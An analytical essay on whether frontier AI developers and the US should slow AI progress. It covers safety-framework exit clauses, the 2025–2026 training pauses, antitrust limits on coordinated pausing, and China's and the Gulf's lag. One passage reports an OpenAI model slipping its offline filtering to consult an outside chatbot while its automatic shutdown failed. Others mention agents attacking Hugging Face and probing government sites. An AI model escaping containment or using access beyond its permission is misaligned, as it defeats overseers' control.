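The second premise is weak because every company can believe it. Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, as OpenAI's had. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the cases. Some of these companies may well be much more careful than others, but outsiders can't easily tell.

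The first premise is truer of some delays than of others. Suppose a leading company is three months ahead of its nearest rival, which keeps working at the same speed. If the leader pauses for six weeks, the next level of capability arrives six weeks later than it would have. If the leader pauses for six months, the rival reaches that level three months later than the leader would have, and the rest of the pause changes only who gets there first. A leader pausing alone can therefore delay the frontier by no more than its lead, unless its rivals have been learning from its models and slow down too.

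A company in second place can't delay the frontier by stopping. It can still reduce the number of dangerous systems, which is worth something if each one might escape or be obtained by people who would misuse it.

George would have filled a vacancy, but a new AI company usually adds to the number of laboratories. OpenAI, for example, did not close when some of its former employees founded Anthropic in 2021. To illustrate why this matters, suppose a careless rival has a 90% chance of building a system that would carry a 10% risk of disaster. If a careful company stays out, the world faces a 9% risk. If the careful company builds its own system, which carries a 5% risk, and this persuades the rival to give up, the total risk falls to 5%. If the rival is still as likely to build, the total risk rises to 1 − (0.95 × 0.91), or 13.55%. To make the world safer by its presence alone, the careful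 company would have to cut the chance that its rival builds from 90% to below about 42%.

The company could instead make the rival more careful. In the same example, the rival's risk would have to fall from 10% to below 4.7%. The company could also use its models to protect everyone else. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other AI, but he adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness (quoted in Willison, 2026).

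These calculations are about whether to enter the race. Leaving it is different because many of the company's engineers and computers would probably go to its competitors, so quitting might achieve less than never starting would have.

### The exits in company safety frameworks

The leading developers have each published a framework that describes which capabilities would be dangerous and what safeguards those capabilities would require. The three best-known frameworks all allow the developer to depart from its commitments if competitors are less strict.

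Anthropic's policy has changed most. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, the company promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. It could imagine loosening the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. The October 2024 revision allowed more exceptions. It said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if any other developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, because the extra risk Anthropic caused would be small. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

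In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause with version 3. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. If the danger is serious and it has a significant lead, it commits to delaying development until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer has that lead.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to reduce its own safety requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind uses looser wording in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It describes some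 safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, which do society little good unless everyone adopts them, and says that its own adoption may depend on what others do.

These clauses turn the replaceability argument into company policy. The argument has some merit for misuse, because a safeguard that stops criminals from using one model does little good if they can use an equally capable one elsewhere. But it is weak when the danger is that the developer's own model escapes, since a competitor's carelessness does not make an escape less harmful.

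The clauses also work badly together. A promise to remain more protective than the least careful developer lets a company lower its protections almost to that developer's level, and the next company can then cite both of them to justify doing the same. Anthropic's version 3 offers a delay about as long as the company's lead, which is also about how long a delay by one company would hold back the frontier. But two companies that are level have no lead, so a rule like this would never require either of them to stop, however frightened both were.

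Altman's more recent language is stricter than OpenAI's framework. In September 2026 he wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. He also said that the older frameworks focused on releasing finished models, and that OpenAI now writes a safety case before large training runs, which is a structured argument that the work is safe enough. OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework.

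### The delays of 2025 and 2026

In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff feared that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was nearly ready for release, could help people make biological weapons. Other companies were hurrying to release models, and Anthropic was closing an investment round that valued it at more than $61 billion. Amodei ordered more tests anyway. They took almost a week and showed that the model was less dangerous than the staff had feared. He called the decision painful, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025).

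In June 2026, OpenAI argued in a report that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules. The next day, Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Mathematician Noah Giansiracusa thought a slowdown was impossible even without considering China, because "Elon Musk would never slow down" (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*).

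OpenAI then slowed down first, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and imposed new monitoring, which it estimated would add roughly 20% to the cost of running the monitored models.

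Anthropic did not immediately follow. In mid-August it said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it kept to the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described the contrast with OpenAI as a bit of a role reversal. By 2 September, however, both companies had announced training pauses. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry credited the employees' July letter, but the incidents at both companies are at least as likely an explanation.

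On 20 September an OpenAI research model found a gap in the filtering meant to keep it offline, and used it to consult an outside chatbot about a research question. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. OpenAI suspended training, evaluations and any use of tools by its most capable models, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). It abandoned training of the escaped model and planned to start again. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that the company expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops. On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

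Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January, without an incident forcing it to, so that it could improve its security and the model's alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what people intend). Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with the progress by January. Anthropic also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model, paused the general release of new ones, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. Xataka adds that Anthropic moved more than 100 employees to safety work and that OpenAI had asked about a quarter of its production engineers to focus on safety.

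Competitors did not wait for Anthropic. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks after suspending its own training.

How much the six-week delay slowed frontier development depends on the size of Anthropic's lead, which nobody outside the companies knows precisely. If Anthropic was two months ahead of everyone else, the whole delay had an effect, but if it was two weeks ahead, most of the delay only gave OpenAI a better chance of being first. Smaller-scale research continued, so the true delay was probably shorter than six weeks.

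Anthropic also adopted its own version of the waiting period that Amodei wants the law to require, but set it at 14 days rather than 60 to 90. Häggström had compared the September proposals to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After seeing the 14-day period, he said he should have written 85 instead of 50.

Amodei will do less alone than he wants everybody to do, as one would expect from the head of a company that believes restraint is costly. Investors seemed not to mind the cost this time, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day he announced the delay, WPXI reported. But one day's trading proves little, and investors may have liked the announcement because it involved so little restraint.

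### Anthropic and Gulf money

Anthropic has also given up a restraint. In 2024, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its stake in the company, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers for national security reasons. The refusal did not cover all Gulf investors, and an investment vehicle of Mubadala, a state fund in Abu Dhabi, bought the largest part of the stake.

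In July 2025 WIRED published an internal message in which Amodei told employees that Anthropic would now seek investment from the Gulf. He estimated that $100 billion or more was available there and said that staying at the frontier would be much harder without it. He admitted that the money would probably enrich dictators and said he was not thrilled about it, but he wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He wanted investors who would get a financial return but no control, and he still objected to building the largest data centres in the region. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's investment round that September, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor, helped lead the next one in February 2026.

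Amodei's explanation closely follows the first premise of the replaceability argument. Anthropic had tried and failed to persuade the industry to keep its distance from the Gulf. Its competitors were taking the money and planning data centres there, so its refusal put it at a disadvantage without keeping the Gulf states out of AI. He was probably right about that, but Glover's side effects also matter here. Anthropic was known for its scruples, and by changing course just as the sums on offer became very large, it showed everyone else that this scruple was too expensive to keep. Any voluntary restraint that puts a company at a greater disadvantage as the race goes on is open to the same pressure.

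### The race to the top

Anthropic justifies competing despite its worries mainly with a theory that Amodei calls the race to the top. In this theory, a leading company adopts a safe practice and shows that it is commercially viable, and competitors copy it because they want the same employees, customers and reputation. Amodei gives an example from recruitment. When candidates tell him they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

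If this works well enough, the careful company in the numerical example could cut its rival's risk by more than half, as it needed to.

There is some evidence that rivals copy each other's safety measures. Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, the month 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish their own frameworks. The blogger Alberto recounts a faster example from September 2026, when Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and Altman soon announced that OpenAI would admit them too.

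But companies can copy the exceptions as well as the promises. By the spring of 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all had clauses about less careful competitors. And thezvi thinks the promise of employee-like access has not fully held up in practice, because even well-meaning companies have trade secrets to protect. None of this evidence shows how much the copied practices reduce the danger, which is what the theory most needs to show.

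Amodei concedes the largest difficulty, which is that the race to the top works better for a company in the lead, but being in the lead also speeds up the field. thezvi objects that Anthropic is therefore drawing its rivals into two races, one towards safety and one towards superintelligence, and that this is a bad trade if even the safest company is not safe enough. He points out that a company can set a good example from second place. Amodei agrees, but says the method is less powerful from there.

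The commentator Liron Shapira objects that Anthropic makes building AI respectable. If a company as worried as Anthropic is building AI, he said, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes him from a debate with Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles thought Anthropic was well placed to handle the problem but agreed that it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence. Shapira and thezvi both dispute the third premise, that our building the system does not encourage others.

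Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, objects to companies setting the pace of AI development at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them when they get in its way. He particularly doubts that embedded evaluators would work. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the government makes them. Karpf also expects that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the employees beside them will eventually apply for jobs at the company. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

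Karpf's point about incentives is hard to dispute, but it is an argument for making evaluators compulsory and paying them from a source other than the companies, not for ending their work in the meantime. Voluntary access has at least led to published findings that embarrassed the companies.

### Why rivals may not be allowed to agree

If a company that holds back alone can delay the frontier only by the length of its lead, the natural remedy is for all the leading companies to slow down together. In the United States this may be illegal, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to improve products more slowly is a fairly clear example of what the law is meant to prevent.

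Good intentions, such as concern for safety, are a weak defence under American antitrust law. In the 1970s an American society of engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, holding that a defendant can't justify restricting competition by arguing that competition is itself dangerous, since Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

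Judges have reason to be so strict, because rivals who are allowed to agree to slow a dangerous technology could also agree to slow a useful one that would cost them money. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing to hold back the development of pollution-control devices, and the companies settled.

Four subscribers to AI services filed such a case on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow down, which they say would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They want an injunction and triple damages. Their case relies almost entirely on executives' public statements, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for some conversations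 about safety. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk.

An antitrust suit against the companies may well fail. Companies that independently reach the same conclusion have not made an agreement, even if they announce it on the same day, and sharing methods of monitoring AI agents is different from setting a common speed. Each company also decided on its own later delay, at a different time. But the threat of triple damages gives company lawyers a good reason to forbid the conversation in which rivals would agree on how long to wait.

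*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' complaint that the companies took a "shortcut" by substituting collective restraint for individual accountability. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down alone. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they also do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. American courts have protected joint lobbying since the 1960s, even when competitors seek rules that would limit competition. So the companies may jointly ask the government for a slowdown that they may not arrange among themselves.

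*Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes four ways for developers to pause when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. They could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree with one another in advance to pause, or all hire the same auditor and pause when any of their models fails. The law could also require them to run the tests and pause if a model fails. Competition law causes the most problems for the agreement and the shared auditor, which are also the options that would let companies rely on each other without government involvement. It hardly affects voluntary pausing, but under that option each company has to guess what the others will do.

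A government waiver would make the agreement lawful, and Congress could grant one without writing any rules for AI. But a waiver would help only companies that wanted to slow down, and any of them could leave when the disadvantage became too great, as Anthropic did over the Gulf. A law would also bind companies that would never have signed the agreement.

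## Whether China or Saudi Arabia would take the lead

Congress has no authority over developers in Beijing or Riyadh. Officials who oppose a slowdown predict that these developers would keep going and soon take the lead, and they think this would be worse than the danger a slowdown avoids. China has its own leading developers and is trying to make its own chips, while Saudi Arabia has money and energy but must buy most of the other things it needs to develop AI.

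### How far behind China is

Since 2023 every model at the frontier has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of capability. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Other estimates from 2026 range from about three to ten months, mostly because they measure different things.

How far Chinese models appear to trail the frontier depends heavily on the test. Kimi K3 reached the top of a popular coding leaderboard within hours of its release by Moonshot AI in July 2026, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by British and American government testers, found that it did much worse than the newest frontier models on hacking tasks. Chris McGuire,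 in a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations, interpreted the study as showing a gap of about six months. Developers can also tune their models for tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open-weight models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. CAISI, the American tester, estimated in April that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026).

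Some figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country. On Epoch AI's index, open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. This gap is a reasonable estimate of how far China is behind, because Chinese companies publish the weights of most of their best models. But they don't publish all of them, and a few good open-weight models are American.

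Small differences in scores can also correspond to large differences in time. Stanford University's AI Index found the best Chinese model only 2.7% behind the best American one in March 2026, as Hajdari noted. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026) describes how Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, converts scores into time by looking up when a closed model first matched each open one. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, only because 29 days had passed without a better open model.

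Raschka's figure, like nearly all the others, measures how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. For a slowdown, the time Chinese developers would need to match today's best American model matters more. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the forward-looking gap and points out that it is a forecast based on assumptions about chips, talent and how much AI speeds up research.

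Finally, all these comparisons use public models. American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, whereas Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, adds about two months to the American lead for this reason. A reasonable working estimate of the lead is therefore six or seven months for public models and eight or nine for the best models each side has.

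### What 16 times the compute is worth

In December 2026 ChinaTalk analyzed how a slowdown in American AI would affect Chinese AI, building on a calculation by the Institute for Progress. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, this should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. The actual lead is about half that. The institute attributes the 6.5-month difference to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

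If each doubling of compute adds about the same amount of progress, the lead follows the logarithm of the compute ratio. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth 13 / 4 = 3.25 months. The lead in months is then

3.25 × log₂(R) − D

where R is American compute divided by Chinese compute, and D is the number of months that Chinese developers gain by distillation. With R at 16 and D at 6.5, the lead is 13 − 6.5 = 6.5 months. Since 6.5 months is two doublings, distillation helps Chinese companies as much as four times as many chips would, which is how 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts it.

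Suppose the American government now made its companies use less compute while China carried on as before. The table shows the lead, in months, once both sides had adjusted.

| American compute kept | Lead from compute alone | Lead if distillation is always worth 6.5 months | Lead if distillation always recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 13 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Half | 9.75 | 3.25 | 4.9 |
| A quarter | 6.5 | 0 | 3.25 |
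| An eighth | 3.25 | −3.25 | 1.6 |

The −3.25 is not credible because nobody can pull ahead by copying a weaker model, so the last column is a better guide to deep cuts. If American companies lost half their compute, the United States would probably keep a lead of three to five months. ChinaTalk similarly concludes that restricting inputs would eliminate a large part of the lead but probably not all of it.

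A fixed cap is more dangerous than a one-time cut because Chinese compute would keep growing while the cap stayed the same. With Chinese compute doubling every year, the lead would disappear after two years if distillation were always worth 6.5 months, and after four if it always recovered half. A cap that only one country observed would therefore have to rise over time or expire.

Lighter rules would hardly affect the lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety campaigners' concrete demands would affect the race by perhaps 1% or 2%. If complying with them used 2% of American compute, the formula implies that the lead would shrink by about three days.

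The formula also implies that doubling China's compute would hurt the United States as much as halving US compute. David Sacks has said that "every month counts" in the race. Yet 80,000 Hours points out that he pushed to loosen limits on Nvidia's chip sales abroad while he was the White House's AI adviser.

### Delaying releases

A government could instead let companies build at full speed but make them wait longer before releasing each finished model. Chinese developers can't distil a model until they can use it, so the delay would slow them too.

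They also benefit from American progress in other ways. ChinaTalk calls all of this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind a leader. A follower knows which methods have worked, and can buy training data and practice tasks for a fraction of their original price once they are a few months old. It can also steal secrets or hire people who know them. ChinaTalk therefore suspects that following is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months.

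American developers might delay public releases by an extra six months, starting with a lead of 6.5 months in public models and 8.5 months in each side's best models. If Chinese developers lost six months of progress as a result, they would still be 6.5 months behind the public American models, but 14.5 months behind the internal ones. If they lost none, they would almost catch up with the public models, but would still be 8.5 months behind the internal ones. In both cases, the American lead in what developers could build would be at least as large as before.

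That makes release delays attractive to anyone who worries mainly about China. Delays do much less to prevent loss of control, because capabilities would keep growing inside the companies. A government could, however, combine delays with limits on inputs. American companies would also lose sales, though ChinaTalk doubts that all the lost revenue would go to Chinese companies.

### Where the estimate could be wrong

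The argument is weaker if distillation matters less than the Institute for Progress thinks. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, notes that developers mostly use distilled data to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, which he thinks produces the large gains. He also thinks Chinese companies could hire their own experts to produce the preparatory data, but prefer distillation because it is much cheaper. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* adds that the effects of the distillation Anthropic has described are very mixed and hard to measure. Moonshot has denied that distillation produced the gains in Kimi K3.

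But there is good evidence that distillation can be powerful. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. The same article reports Saif Khan's estimate that the gap could almost double without distillation. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, forbade his own AI staff to distil other companies' models, which he would have had less reason to do if he thought distillation made little difference. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* relays a Chinese report that he thought copying Claude might keep closing the gap but would make it hard to surpass Claude.

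The compute ratio is also uncertain. Just Security reported that the Federal Reserve found in October 2025 that the United States had about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14%, a ratio of only 5.3. With that ratio, the formula gives a lead of nearly eight months from compute alone, which is close to the actual gap and leaves little for distillation to explain. The ratio of 16 seems more relevant because it compares what the leading developers on each side can use, while the Federal Reserve measured whole countries. Still, the lower ratio would imply that Chinese developers would keep most of their speed if American developers slowed down.

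Chinese companies might also be better at using the chips they have. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* considers three ways for a developer with little compute to keep up: inventing better methods faster than its rivals, copying their methods, and training on their models' outputs. Only the first could take the developer past the frontier. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can consistently invent better methods faster, since American companies can run more experiments and learn from published Chinese improvements.

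American companies are already trying to stop distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. But users can still see a coding model's actions, and Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign accounts. If the new defences last, China's lag should grow towards 13 months, which would let the United States slow down more without losing its lead. Delaying releases would then achieve less, because Chinese developers would already have lost much of the benefit of distillation. Chinese companies might also learn to do without American models, which would give them a better chance of taking the lead.

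China's supply of chips has become less secure too. About a quarter of its AI compute comes from data centres abroad and another fifth from smuggled chips, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. In November 2026 the United States extended its controls to overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies. If Chinese developers lost all their overseas compute and replaced none of it, the formula implies a setback of about 1.3 months. Some companies could face much longer delays. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that the same loss could increase the time between Moonshot's major releases from six months to more than a year. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that the national gap might widen to nine months.

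China's own chips can't make up the shortfall soon. Its leading memory maker, CXMT, has begun producing a type of memory that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of the output is usable. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that China's other supposed advantages would matter little during a short slowdown. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't substitute for chips. And of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

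The estimate's most serious weakness is that it comes from years when people did most AI research. If AI takes over much of that work, a rule against using it could set a country back far more than a cut in compute would. Suppose automation doubles the speed of progress, which is roughly the effect METR has found at Anthropic. The United States forbids automated research as soon as it becomes possible, but China, which is 6.5 months behind, does not. China reaches the same point 6.5 months later, starts progressing twice as fast, and catches up after another 6.5 months. This assumes that China has enough compute to automate research on the same scale, which is doubtful. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would also reduce the lead much less than a complete prohibition. But a country that gave up automated research entirely while its rival did not could lose its lead within a year or two.

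### What China does and says

China already regulates AI more tightly than the United States in some ways. It has binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, and it requires companies to label AI-generated content. Chinese models must pass government reviews of their safety and content before release. Hajdari writes that these reviews do not cover changes made after release, and that many Chinese developers lack the compute for extensive safety training.

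China's AI rules mostly concern what the public sees. Its 2023 measures on generative AI exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public, so they would not have covered an unreleased prototype like OpenAI's. China has no comprehensive AI law yet, though the government confirmed in May 2026 that it was speeding up work on one.

Chinese officials are becoming more interested in the risk of losing control of AI. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned in an essay on AI governance that frontier models were showing signs of slipping out of human control and that runaway progress might endanger humanity. The essay is not policy, but the Party uses *Qiushi* to explain its thinking to its own officials, so the warning was meant for them as well as for foreigners.

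None of this has produced support for a slowdown. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who directs a large state laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "Development is paramount". Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, not powerful people with interests of their own. The Free Press Journal reported that both would accept some limits. Gao would restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, and Gong wants to require companies to report accidents. Amodei would probably support both ideas. Gao's limit, if applied strictly, might even restrict some of the recursive self-improvement that Amodei wants to slow.

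Chinese state media mostly treat the American debate as an attempt to contain China. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, quotes the scholar Xin Qiang's warning that governance should not become a tool to lock in existing advantages. A Foreign Ministry spokesman answered Amodei's September essay by criticising "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) likewise describes distillation as a widely accepted technique that American laboratories now call theft.

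This reading is self-serving but not absurd. Amodei wrote that democracies should keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible" so that they can slow down without falling behind. To a Chinese official, that is a proposal for the United States to slow down only after ensuring that China stays behind.

China might still restrain its own companies for its own reasons. In 2020 regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's public offering, which would have been the largest in history, days before it was due. Beijing will therefore sometimes sacrifice a great deal of money to keep control. Trivium China, a research firm, discusses reported talks between the commerce ministry and three AI developers about controlling exports of model weights. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* discusses whether China would license, lock down or freely release a model with the hacking abilities of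 Claude Mythos, which alarmed the White House. A government that fears losing control of information has good reason to worry about a hacking tool that anybody can download. But it could keep the model inside China without slowing its development.

The premise that rivals will not slow down is roughly right about China's intentions. But Chinese developers depend on American models and chips, so they would probably lose some speed if American developers slowed down.

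### Saudi Arabia and the Emirates

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched Humain, Saudi Arabia's main AI company, in May 2025. The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund owns it. At the launch, Nvidia agreed to supply 18,000 advanced chips for a first supercomputer, with several hundred thousand to follow over five years. Humain has planned for data centres drawing nearly two gigawatts of power by 2030, about as much as two large nuclear reactors produce. Its chatbot uses ALLaM, a family of models designed for Arabic. ALLaM is useful to people who find American models clumsy in Arabic, but it is far behind the frontier.

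Humain can't buy the best American chips without the US government's permission. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised it to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a fairly typical rate, one training run of 10²⁷ operations, roughly the size of today's largest, would occupy all 35,000 for about 11 months. That would leave none for experiments and reinforcement learning, which frontier developers also need compute for. They also need many more expert researchers than Humain has.

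Without American chips, Saudi Arabia has no realistic way to build a frontier model in the next few years. It doesn't make advanced chips, and Huawei, the obvious alternative supplier, can't make enough for China. Saudi Arabia could further train a Chinese open-weight model, which would give it a capable system for its own use, but it would then be behind Chinese developers, who are themselves behind American ones.

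Saudi Arabia is more likely to host foreign AI developers than to take the lead itself. In November 2025, Elon Musk's xAI and Humain announced a 500-megawatt data centre there. If the United States restricted training at home, a developer might move its largest runs to a country with cheap energy and a welcoming government, much as some manufacturers move to countries with weaker pollution laws.

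Chinese companies have shown that AI work can move abroad. In 2025, according to 80,000 Hours, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending the data over the internet might have taken months. They planned to train a model on about 300 servers they had rented there, then fly home with it. If developers will do this to get around limits on chips, some would do the same if training were restricted.

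An American company would find it harder to escape regulation, however. Its managers and most of its researchers live in the United States, and Congress could write a law that applies to the company wherever it trains its models. If the whole company moved, it would still need American chips, and the Commerce Department could make obeying American safety rules a condition of the export licence. The company would probably also want American customers, and Congress could regulate any model sold to them. The European Union's AI Act similarly covers models sold in Europe, wherever developers trained them.

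This control weakens once the chips have arrived, because Washington could refuse to sell Humain the next generation but could not easily switch off the chips already in Riyadh. The risk that Saudi Arabia will undercut American restraint therefore depends largely on how many chips the United States sells it and on what terms. If the US government approves those sales, it helps create the risk it would be citing if it later used Saudi Arabia as a reason not to regulate.

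The United Arab Emirates is further along than Saudi Arabia, with more experience and better researchers, but it depends on the same suppliers. In 2023 an Abu Dhabi institute released Falcon 180B, then one of the best open-weight models, which it had trained on American chips rented from Amazon. In 2025 an Abu Dhabi university released a reasoning model built on one of Alibaba's models. OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 are partners in Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, and G42 received permission for the same number of chips as Humain.

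Neither country is therefore likely to take the lead by itself. Both could still matter a good deal as places where others train frontier models, particularly if the United States regulates training at home but not what American companies do abroad.

### What a few months' lead is worth

Even if the United States lost its lead by slowing down, that would defeat the case for a slowdown only if losing the lead were worse than the danger avoided. Officials often treat it as obvious that losing the lead would be worse. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, has said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

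Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, reject the comparison with a race because AI has no finish line. The Americans won the space race when they reached the moon, but a country that builds the best AI model can still be overtaken. Arbel and Tokson also argue that a leader's progress speeds up its followers. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasoned at length before answering. OpenAI disclosed little about the method, but o1's success showed others that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later.

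Some technological leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down, while AI methods spread through papers, products and staff who change jobs. But AI also depends on advanced chips, so a lead in chips may last longer than a lead in models.

A short lead is probably not worth much commercially either. The Center for China Analysis's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) notes that the most popular model among users of the coding tool Cursor changed nearly every month in 2025. When customers switch that easily, a short lead will not make one company or country permanently dominant.

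In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) rejects three assumptions behind the policy of giving up safety rules to win the race: that the lead gained will last, that regulation slows innovation substantially, and that the faster country will be safer. The gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a country that drops its safety rules gives up lasting protection for a brief advantage. Its rivals soon get the same dangerous capabilities, which leaves nobody protected.

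His first point is strong, but it applies to rivals' leads too. If leads disappear within months, the United States could recover quickly from falling behind, provided it could still draw on what its rivals had learned. The second point is weaker. Much of the research Abiri cites is about environmental rules, and the history of American medicines suggests that some kinds of regulation slow innovation a great deal. His third point depends on how dangerous the technology is, which the two sides dispute.

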